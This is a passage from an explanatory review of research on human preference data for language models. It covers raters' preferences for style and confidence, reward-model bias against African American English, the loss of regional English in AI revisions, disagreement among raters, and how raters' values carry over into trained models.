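|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |

All the groups favoured the same traits, and non-experts favoured them slightly more. For formal language, MultiPref's experts and non-experts differ by about 0.02, while LMArena and PRISM differ by 0.14. This suggests that the questions, answers and setting matter more than the kind of rater. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because LMArena's voters and PRISM's participants may differ more from each other than MultiPref's two groups do.

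Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on simpler rules of thumb. A rater who can't tell whether a medical answer is right can still see that it is long, tidy and formal. This fits one explanation Juzek and Ward offered for overused words, that raters use style as a shortcut for quality. But the comparison didn't measure how long raters took or how well they understood the answers.

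It is also the closest evidence here on whether professionals pass on their own register, and it doesn't support the simplest version of that idea, that more expert raters make a model more formal. However, it treats all experts as one group and measures formality in general. Lawyers might reward "pursuant to" and doctors "contraindicated" without either group preferring formal prose overall. A direct test would be to write answers to legal questions in both contract prose and plain English, then show both versions to lawyers and to equally educated people in other fields. Training a separate model on each group's choices would then show whether the lawyers' register carried over.

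Community Alignment recorded its raters' backgrounds, which allows another comparison within a single project. The raters disagreed most about the use of paragraphs instead of lists. Most disliked paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent preferred them. The preference varied with age, gender and education. Countries differed significantly in how willing their raters were to accept loose prose, instead of an outline or a formal template, when someone requested a draft such as a letter. The popular theory assumes regional norms of this kind. But the researchers don't report how large the differences were or which countries' raters were more willing. Raters also began their own conversations, so people in different countries may have asked for different kinds of text.

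### Confident answers

Groups disagree less about confidence than about formality. On LMArena and in PRISM, raters picked the more confident answer about 61 percent of the time. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question did 14 points worse, and Reddit's readers favoured definitive answers by 8 points. On contested subjects, however, PRISM's raters marked down answers that asserted a definite opinion by 8 points, and answers that declined to give any opinion by 14.

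InstructGPT's raters seemed to do the opposite and reward hedging, which OpenAI's instructions had encouraged. Anthropic gave its raters much less guidance. The contrast makes it more likely that InstructGPT's hedging came from the instructions rather than from cautious raters, although the projects also differed in their raters, prompts and models.

Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF might learn to avoid expressing uncertainty even when it is warranted. They cite earlier research by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, which found that training on this dataset increases overconfidence.

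Raters may have chosen confident answers because they were correct rather than because they sounded confident. The language model that labelled the traits for Findeis and colleagues tended to mark the same answer as both more confident and more factually correct. Confidence is also hard for people to judge. Two of the researchers labelled about 100 pairs by hand, and when both thought the answers differed in confidence, they agreed on which was more confident only 67 percent of the time.

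### Changing the choices before training

Once developers know what a dataset rewards, they can change the data. The strongest preference that Movva and colleagues found on LMArena was against refusals, which carried a 31-point penalty. Many of these refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, but voters chose the chatbot that complied. The researchers swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the clearest cases and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent. Its performance in other areas, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change measurably.

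Developers could also try reversing votes that favor formal wording, although this experiment didn't, and it tested a reward model instead of a finished chatbot. Reversing votes for toxic answers corrects a mistake, at least by the developer's standards. It would be harder to justify reversing votes for "it is" over "it's", because that would only replace the raters' taste with the developer's.

Adapting answers to each user avoids that choice. Movva and colleagues tried this for paragraphs versus lists and kept everything else the same for everyone. They estimated each rater's preference from up to 16 conversations. This improved predictions of the raters' other choices by only about 1 percent, but a developer could adapt style this way without also limiting people to political views they already hold.

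### African American English and reward models

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared how 17 reward models treat African American English and what is usually called standard American English. The paper calls these African American Language and White Mainstream English.

One study took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, each with a better and a worse answer. It converted the prompts and answers into African American English using two sets of rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. One set changes grammar, and the other changes spelling to reflect pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" One reward model scored a refusal higher with the original wording, but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher with the converted wording.

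The researchers also used 2,365 pairs of texts. In each pair, one text was African American English written by a person, mostly on Twitter, and the other gave the same content in mainstream English. The table gives score differences as Cohen's d, the average gap divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Test | Result across the 17 reward models |
|---|---|
| Picking the better answer after conversion | 1 to 7 points less accurate, 4 on average; significant for 12 models |
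| Scoring the original against the converted answer | All scored the original higher, with d from 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Scoring mainstream against human-written African American English | 6 scored mainstream higher, 9 scored it lower, 2 showed no clear difference |
| Answering a prompt in converted African American English | All scored a mainstream answer higher, with d from 0.34 to 0.85 |

Mire and colleagues conclude that reward models are biased against African American English and steer conversations towards mainstream English. That conclusion depends heavily on RewardBench answers converted into African American English. In an earlier validation of the spelling rules used in the conversion, linguistics students who speak the variety rated the results only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. A classifier trained on tweets put the probability of African American English at 6 percent for the original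 answers, 10 percent after conversion, and 39 percent for texts that people had written. The reward models may therefore have been reacting partly to unusual spelling. On the texts that people had written, more models favoured African American English than mainstream English. That test is also limited, because reward models normally score responses to prompts, and these texts were mostly social media posts and answered no prompt.

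The results don't show that raters dislike African American English either, because raters had hardly ever judged it. Mire and colleagues ran the same classifier on samples from the public datasets behind these reward models and found very little text that resembled the variety. A reward model trained on such data has to rely on what it learned elsewhere, including in pretraining, and a low score for unfamiliar English may come from that.

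It is also unclear what speakers of African American English want from a chatbot. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which these speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. If raters who speak the dialect felt the same way, adding more of them would not necessarily produce a model that writes as they speak.

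### Regional English that models edit out

Many people use chatbots to improve text they have written. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, presented at the CHI 2026 conference by Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, tested how this affects regional English. The researchers collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles, of which 601 were in Indian English, 261 in Singaporean, 89 in Nigerian and 539 in American. They listed 108 regional markers, such as "do the needful" and the Singaporean particle "lah", and found 624 uses of them. Five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then revised every text under each of three instructions, producing 22,350 revisions.

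The headline result, that the models removed 10.26 percent of the markers on average, understates the loss. The researchers averaged the removal rates for each revision, and their sample sizes indicate that they counted texts without any markers as having lost nothing. When they counted the markers themselves, they found that the models had removed 53.1 percent under the instruction to make the text "more professional & grammatically correct".

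| Type of marker | Example | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | "Respected sir" becomes "Hello" | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "Discuss about" becomes "Discuss" | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "Revert back" becomes "Respond" | 37.1% |

The instruction accounts for some of this, since a model might reasonably take "more professional" to mean standard business English. But when the researchers told the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions", the average loss per revision fell only from 11.6 to 8.2 percent. The researchers also argue that a revision can keep a marker but lose its meaning, for example by reducing "kindly", which expresses respect for rank in Indian English, to ordinary politeness.

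The average loss ranged from 3.5 percent for Qwen3-8B to 20.5 percent for Mistral-7B. The researchers suggest that Qwen's human feedback covered more varieties of English, but they did not test this. Qwen's revisions also strayed furthest from the meaning of the originals, so its lower loss doesn't mean it edited more faithfully overall. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether preference learning, example answers or pretraining caused the models to remove these markers.

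Two other studies are consistent with this. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026), an automatic revision of a learner's essay corrected the grammar but also reduced the repetition of "As we know", a habit that fits descriptions of Indian English. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that AI suggestions changed Indian participants' writing style as well as leaving out Indian foods, festivals and public figures.

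In the CHI study, models removed conventions of courtesy more often than anything else. This counts against the theory that chatbots write Nigerian English, and against Rohit Aggarwal's suggestion about ChatGPT's polite emails, which assumed that such conventions had passed from raters to the model. If they had passed from raters in Nigeria or India, models should at least keep "my dear" or "kindly" when a user writes it.

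The evidence is not decisive, because the study has few Nigerian texts, gives no separate rate for them, and didn't test ChatGPT or Llama. A model told to make a text sound professional may also remove expressions that it would use in its own writing. The result also fits the weaker claim that raters made models more formal in general, because a more formal model would replace "do the needful" with "take necessary action" too.

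## How much raters disagree, and how far their backgrounds explain it

Two people who compare the same pair of chatbot answers pick the same one about 60 to 80 percent of the time. Most recent studies find that facts such as a rater's nationality, age or education predict individual judgements poorly. If disagreements did follow these traits, a company's choice of raters would largely decide what its model learns. The most direct test used only American raters, so it provides little evidence about the theory that chatbots write Nigerian English.

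### Agreement rates

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two people give the same judgement. Three early projects reported it.

| Project | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize* | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| *Learning to summarize* | Raters with researchers | 77% |
| InstructGPT | Raters who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Second group of raters | 77.3% |
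| Anthropic, 2022 | Raters with researchers | about 63% |

OpenAI selected its raters for agreement, which Anthropic didn't do, and this may explain some of the gap. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another no more often than its raters did, so careless or badly briefed raters can't be the only reason for disagreement.

Percentages can mislead when one judgement is much more common than the other. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

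alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Suppose two raters label ten answers as safe or harmful and agree on eight. In one batch, they agree that four answers are safe and four are harmful. Their 20 labels are evenly split, so two labels drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 10 × 10 / (20 × 19), or 0.526, and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.526, or 0.62. In another batch, all eight answers they agree on are safe. Now 18 labels are "safe" and two are "harmful", so the expected disagreement is only 0.189. Alpha falls to −0.06, which means the raters agree slightly less than expected by chance, even though they still agree on 80 percent of the answers.

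When raters choose between two answers shown in random order, they would agree about half the time by chance, so alpha is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one. That gives about 0.45 for InstructGPT's training raters and 0.26 for Anthropic's comparison.

Neither statistic would reveal a slight stylistic preference. If each rater picked a certain wording 52.4 percent of the time, two raters would agree 50.1 percent of the time. This would look like random noise to a developer checking agreement, even though training could turn the preference into a strong habit in the model.

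### Three datasets that recorded who the raters were

Most preference data can't show how far raters disagree, because only one person judged each prompt. This is true of both HH-RLHF and PRISM.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, took the opposite approach and had 123 Americans judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They aimed for equal numbers from 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, and later removed 19 raters for poor work. A rater's verdict counted as "unsafe" if they answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. Just over 60 percent of verdicts were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure".

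The company's safety experts also judged every conversation, and they disagreed with the majority of raters on 34 percent of them. In 30 percent of all conversations, the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe. The reverse happened in 4 percent. A model trained on the majority's labels would therefore be more permissive than one trained on the experts' labels.

Among the ethnic groups, Latino raters agreed with each other most on a measure of inter-rater reliability, which corrects for chance, but white raters had the largest share who gave the most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic traits affect perceptions of safety more than others. They also say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

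Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants filled in a survey, then chatted with models and scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In the survey, they largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100, though people who value fluency may still disagree about what good writing is. They were much more divided on whether a chatbot should share their values, where the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26.

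Participants' favourite models varied by region. One version of Llama ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation may be due to chance, since random samples of 100 participants also produced very different rankings. In the American sample, only 45 percent of people would pick the most popular model first if they saw it beside three others.

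Kirk and colleagues also simulated groups of 100 Americans choosing one model for everybody. When all 100 were white, the average outcome for the whole American sample was, if anything, better than when the group was representative, but non-white participants were worse off.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta project that began with a survey of 15,000 people. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel advice, and chose among four answers in a local language. One answer was an ordinary Llama response, and the researchers had selected the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them. Most of the requests concerned two contrasts from the World Values Survey: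 secular against traditional values, and self-expression against economic and physical security.

People's choices varied widely within each of the five countries. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely, and an AI judge scored the answers on the same two scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41 percent of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both scales.

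The difference between people and models is probably somewhat exaggerated. People chose from answers written to be far apart, while the models could write anything. Each person's score was also based on only about seven requests per scale, if the two contrasts were equally common, so it would vary a lot even if the person chose at random. Each model's score averaged its answers to all the relevant requests, so it varied less by chance. Still, chance variation can't explain why nearly all the models were on the same side.

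This uniformity also limits what a model can learn from raters. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time, so raters who wanted such an answer seldom had one to choose. Asking the model for four answers with "diverse values" raised the figure to 60 percent. The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement directly.

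### What a rater's background predicts

A better test of how much background matters is whether it helps predict an individual's judgement. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five datasets, including DICES, in which 2,614 people gave 147,297 ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The researchers trained Llama 3 to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus a number identifying the rater.

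Demographics improved the predictions a little when the model already had other ratings by the same people. Each rater's identifying number improved them much more, and adding demographics to that number made no substantial difference. Demographics barely helped predict ratings by people who were new to the model.

The researchers then found that the apparent benefit of demographics came mostly from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. The description identified each of these raters, so the model could recall how that person rated. There was no consistent improvement for raters with common combinations, which means the model had learned very little about groups.

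Two studies from 2026 are consistent with this. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) described a rater to five open models and asked how such a person would judge a text, without training the models on ratings. The models matched people best when given at most a few well-chosen traits, and giving them every available trait generally made the match worse. Four of the five did best on politeness with no description, while one or two traits often helped on toxicity. The best combination for Mistral was political affiliation and whether the rater was LGBTQ, which raised its agreement with people (weighted kappa) from 0.276 to 0.323. The study tests what models have learned about groups, so a failure could mean that a model has learned too little about them rather than that the groups are similar.

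The other study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), brought back 530 of PRISM's participants two years later. It trained one model on everyone's pooled ratings and another that also learned a short code for each participant. In blind tests, people chose the first answer from the personalised model 31.8 percent of the time, from the pooled model 28.5 percent and from the original model 22 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from tastes that participants shared, and much of that shared taste was for longer answers. PRISM's median participant had made only 19 comparisons, and with so little data on each person, the personalised model may understate individual differences.

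Older studies found a greater role for background. Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens reported in 2023 that raters' backgrounds were related to how they judged offensiveness and politeness. Both later worked on *Beyond Demographics*, which used the same data. The findings are compatible, because groups can differ on average even when knowing someone's group does little to predict their ratings. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point. A large study would easily detect the difference, but group membership would explain only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings. Hu and Collier estimated in 2024 that demographic, social and behavioural traits together explained less than 10 percent of the variation in existing datasets of subjective judgements.

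This evidence has two gaps as a test of the theory about regional English. All the raters in Orlikowski and colleagues' five datasets were American, so the study couldn't test the effect of country, and the raters were judging offence, politeness or sentiment rather than choosing the better-written answer. National habits of formality, such as those Community Alignment found hints of, could affect ratings more than age differences among Americans do.

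A small effect could also matter. Preference learning responds to the average choice, so a group difference too weak to predict one person's choices can still shift the model. If a fifth of raters came from one country and chose "it is" over "it's" 80 percent of the time, while the rest had no preference, "it is" would win 56 percent of comparisons. At β = 0.1, training would multiply its odds by 11. No study has found such a group, but one could exist even if demographics predict individual choices poorly.

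### Ratings without a settled preference

Some disagreement may not reflect people's preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have no real opinion and produce one because the task requires an answer. Survey researchers have known this since the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. In other cases, people form a view on the spot, so their answer depends on what the question's wording brings to mind.

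The researchers found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM that the same person had rated, and in 136 of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. Among pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 percent of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

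The paper's most striking claim is that removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority's harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that drew five raters at a time. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms (11 percent), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 (7 percent). These 28 changes equal 18.7 percent of the prompts, so the 18.6 percent figure may combine the two results. Because removing the consistent raters also changed labels, some of the effect may come from drawing on fewer people. Removing a random half would show how much.

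The definition of "inconsistent" is also questionable. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random groups of requests. But a theme can contain both mild and severe requests, which a careful rater should score differently.

The best reply to the broader argument is a theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). If raters' errors are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, a reward model trained on enough comparisons still ranks answers by their average value to raters. Random inconsistency means that more comparisons are needed, but it doesn't favour one answer over another. PRISM's returning participants also had fairly stable views. When shown the description of good chatbot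 behaviour they had written in 2023, 92 percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though it is easy to agree with one's own statement. When they both scored and ranked four models after the same conversations, their scores and rankings gave the same favourite 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance.

Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the errors are not random. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. This would violate the theorem's condition if inconsistency itself lowered the scores, but lenient raters may vary more for some other reason.

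The same condition matters for style. If raters with no opinion choose by length or formality, as the haste explanation suggests, their errors all favour the same style. A model could then learn formality from people who would say they had no preference for it.

### How a reward model combines conflicting preferences

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, whoever is judging it. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't among the model's inputs, such as a rater's identity. They proved that a reward model trained under the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the pool, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from the pool, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

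With only two answers, the average win rate is just the share of comparisons each one wins. Suppose 70 percent of raters slightly prefer formal answers and choose them 55 percent of the time. The other 30 percent strongly favour informal answers and choose them 90 percent of the time. If everyone does the same number of comparisons, formal answers win

0.70 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.415

or 41.5 percent. The reward model scores informal answers higher, although most raters lean the other way. At β = 0.1, an assistant that began by writing informally half the time would end up doing so 97 percent of the time. The more consistent minority has set the style.

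Whether this is fair depends on why these raters are so consistent. It makes sense for their choices to count for more if they find formal prose hard to read, but if they are just applying a rule from school, they may care no more than other raters do.

In other cases, strong preferences count for too little. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, but a few need the information badly. Each comparison records only which answer a person chose, so a mild preference counts as much as an urgent one. The chatbot therefore stops mentioning the grants, because most users prefer answers without them.

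The result can also depend on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose 60 percent of raters always prefer a formal answer to a casual one, and 40 percent always prefer the casual one, so the formal answer wins. Now add a second casual answer that every rater ranks just below the first. The formal answer beats each casual answer 60 percent of the time, so its average win rate is 60 percent. The first casual answer beats the formal one 40 percent of the time and the second casual one every time, so its average is 70 percent. It now ranks first, although no rater has changed their mind. A company could therefore get a different style from the same raters by changing the model that writes the candidate answers.

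### Keeping disagreement visible

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. One version predicts an average and a variance. The variance is small for an answer that everybody finds acceptable and large for an answer that some people love and others hate.

They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They calculated how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explained, with the rest due to hidden context. In the average-and-variance version of the model, this share was 89 percent for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent when they combined the two without labels. The drop showed that the model had detected the raters' different standards from the unlabeled data.

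Developers can use the predicted range of scores to avoid answers that some raters would strongly reject. The researchers tested this with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 percent of the time. A version that scored each answer by the bottom 1 percent of its predicted range did so 13.4 percent of the time. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only two points lower. Scoring style this way could favour bland prose that nobody dislikes, but the researchers didn't test this.

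A wide range doesn't show whether different people disagree or the same people keep changing their minds. Telling these apart requires recording who made each choice and repeating some questions. Orlikowski and colleagues found that including an identifying number for each rater also helped their model predict the spread of ratings on contested texts. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5 to 8 percent of items a second time, at least 20 items later. In their example, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

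In Coyne's scheme, disagreement is informative mainly when raters represent public opinion, and developers should then record the percentage of raters who chose each answer instead of only the most common choice. Developers would also need to ask raters about accuracy and tone separately. A rater could then report that an answer is accurate but too stiff, and a developer could check the accuracy and treat the stiffness as a matter of taste that other readers may not share.

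## Do raters' values carry over into the model?

Training a model on one group's ratings changes how rude or sympathetic its answers are, though only slightly in the most direct experiment so far. A model's opinions on subjects such as religion, immigration or abortion seem to depend more on its pretraining text and example answers. One reason is that raters rarely choose between answers that disagree on these subjects.

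### Training on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) test this question directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany, and showed each person five answers to prompts about gender, some of them hostile. An open model without safety filtering wrote the answers, sometimes under instructions to respond as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. Participants rated each answer on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness (whether it recognises and considers the user's feelings), sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness.

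The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models, training a separate copy of each model on each group's ratings. They used toxicity ratings to compare women with men, and ratings of emotional awareness for the political and ethnic comparisons. In each comparison, both groups contributed the same number of ratings. GPT-4o mini scored the trained models' answers on a scale from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness.

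| Groups | Difference in their ratings | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men had 18% lower odds of a higher toxicity rating | Women's models scored 0.035 lower on toxicity |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives had 27% higher odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness | Liberals' models scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness |
| White and Black participants | Black participants had 44% higher odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness | White participants' models scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness |

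The middle column gives changes in odds, although the paper's abstract presents such figures as differences in the ratings themselves. If women called an answer toxic half the time, 18 percent lower odds would mean that men called it toxic about 45 percent of the time. If white participants found an answer emotionally aware half the time, Black participants would find it so about 59 percent of the time.

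Living in Germany rather than the United States made no detectable difference to any of the five ratings. Country of residence is the trait most relevant to theories about raters' nationality, but comparing two wealthy Western countries is a weak test of its effect.

The differences between the trained models are small but statistically significant. A gap of 0.049 means that GPT-4o mini judged about five more answers in every hundred to be emotionally aware. Training on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models, about seven times the gap between women's and men's models. For emotional awareness, training on everybody's ratings gained only 0.083, so the gaps between groups were more than half as large as the gain. The ethnic comparison needed very little data, at most 690 ratings per side, because the study had 138 Black participants who rated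 five answers each.

Group differences on one measure did not carry over to the other. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more emotionally aware than those trained on men's, and models trained on different political or ethnic groups' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ in toxicity. Training on either measure still improved the other. Models trained on everybody's ratings of emotional awareness became less toxic, by about 0.146, and models trained on toxicity ratings became more emotionally aware, by 0.068. Group differences might therefore carry over too, but by too little for the experiment to detect.

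#### Why generous raters produced lower scores

Conservative and Black participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware, but the models trained on their ratings showed less emotional awareness. These findings are compatible because DPO learns from pairs of answers, not from the overall level of a group's ratings. Ali and colleagues define the accepted answer in each pair as the one that participants rated higher. If one person rates three answers 2, 3 and 4 and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, DPO learns the same thing from both because they ranked the answers identically.

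The groups must therefore have differed in which answers they preferred, or in how clearly they separated good answers from bad. In all three comparisons, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Women saw more toxicity than men, and liberals and white participants saw less emotional awareness than the groups they were compared with. People who rate most answers highly leave fewer pairs in which one answer is clearly better, so a model has less to learn from their ratings.

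The difference in scores could also come from the scorer, GPT-4o mini. If its standard for emotional awareness is closer to that of liberal and white participants, models trained on those participants' ratings will score higher. Black participants might find the model trained on their own ratings the more emotionally aware of the two. Researchers could test this by asking members of each group to judge the finished models without knowing which is which.

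#### Combining the ratings

About three people rated each answer, and they seldom all agreed. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling these disagreements, using toxicity ratings from all participants.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Most common rating for each answer | −0.158 |
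| One rating per answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information that majority voting discards. Some of the differences come simply from the amount of data. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many examples as keeping one per answer, and requiring unanimity leaves only about one answer in seven. But averaging worked much better than majority voting, even though both start with the same number of answers. With three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. This may be why majority voting did hardly better than using a single rating.

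Switching between averaging and majority voting changed toxicity by 0.071, twice as much as switching between women's and men's ratings. How a company combines ratings can therefore matter more than whether women or men supplied them.

#### How far the result reaches

GPT-4o mini's scores agreed with two human experts 85 percent of the time, but the check covered only 50 answers. Comparing the models would cancel out errors that affect them all equally, but not a bias towards one group's standards. Agreement within the groups was low, with Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44, so "women's ratings" are an average of quite different opinions.

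The seven models had 1 to 14 billion parameters, and all had their safety training removed or weakened, so they had plenty of room to become less toxic. A commercial assistant might change less. The study supports the idea that raters' norms can carry over into a model, but it doesn't show that their style does, because it didn't measure formality, vocabulary or variety of English.

### The same ratings, different base models

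Ali and colleagues varied the raters and used the same models each time. Christian and colleagues instead compared reward models that learned from the same preference data but started from different language models. One developer had built two such reward models, one on Google's Gemma and one on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

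To check whether this pattern was general, the researchers tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead. They used a dictionary in which psychologists have sorted words into agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "freedom", "success" and "ability"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love", "family" and "friends"). When the question asked for the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

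Both kinds of model gave high scores to words about communion, so they differ in degree. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five about communion and none about agency. For a Llama-based model, the averages were 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

Raters could still be the cause, because reward models usually start from assistants that have already learned from their own company's raters. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities that Gemma and Llama themselves assign to these words, and found the same split in versions that had only been pretrained. The split also appeared in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 assistants that they compared, and it generally grew with model size.

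#### How much preference data it takes

The researchers next trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed only during the first third of training. In further experiments with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a different collection, more data reduced the gap more, but a substantial reduction took roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

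A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed clearly from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team used a technique that preserves the original model's abilities and may also preserve its leanings.

Large companies can collect more data than this, as Meta did for Llama 2. But few comparisons involve anything like a choice between love and freedom, so most of them do little to change how a reward model ranks those words. Formality and length vary in a much larger share of pairs, so raters' preferences about them probably replace a reward model's original biases sooner.

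Pretraining can also affect the finished assistant twice, once through the assistant's own starting probabilities and once through the reward model's scores.

All of this is consistent with Ali and colleagues' findings, because raters can shift a model a little while it keeps much of its original character. The two studies measured different things, so they don't show which influence is larger. They also tested very different kinds of output. Christian and colleagues mostly scored one-word answers, and a leaning towards "freedom" may have little effect on a long answer about tax or parenting.

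### Which training stage sets a model's opinions

A more realistic test is to ask a model contentious questions at each stage of its training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* with base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They trained the models first on example answers and then on preference data, saving copies along the way. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, adapted from PRISM's conversations. One question was whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

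Training on example answers quickly changed the opinions the models expressed, even though neither of the two datasets was meant to teach values. The direction of the change depended on the dataset. WildChat consists of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 72 percent of its relevant answers were neutral. Training on it made a small Llama model's answers about immigration 38 percentage points more neutral, and most of that change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca contains machine-written answers to everyday tasks, and 67 percent of the relevant ones were supportive. Training the same Llama model on it made the model's answers 15 points more supportive but hardly more neutral.

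In both cases the example answers came from another model, so no rater or contractor was directly involved. An older chatbot's caution can pass to a new model in this way. OpenAI's raters and instructions may have helped produce that caution, so their influence could reach models the raters never worked on.

Preference learning changed opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues used two common datasets, HH-RLHF (human choices) and UltraFeedback (AI feedback). They describe the changes as minimal, which is fair for most of their results. But they also report that with UltraFeedback, support on climate change rose 27 points under one training method and 20 points under another.

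They attribute the generally small effect to the data, because in most pairs the winning and losing answers took much the same position and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style. A rater who strongly opposes immigration can't express that view by choosing between two balanced answers, but can still choose the more formal one. Ordinary preference data therefore gives raters far more influence over a model's style than over its opinions.

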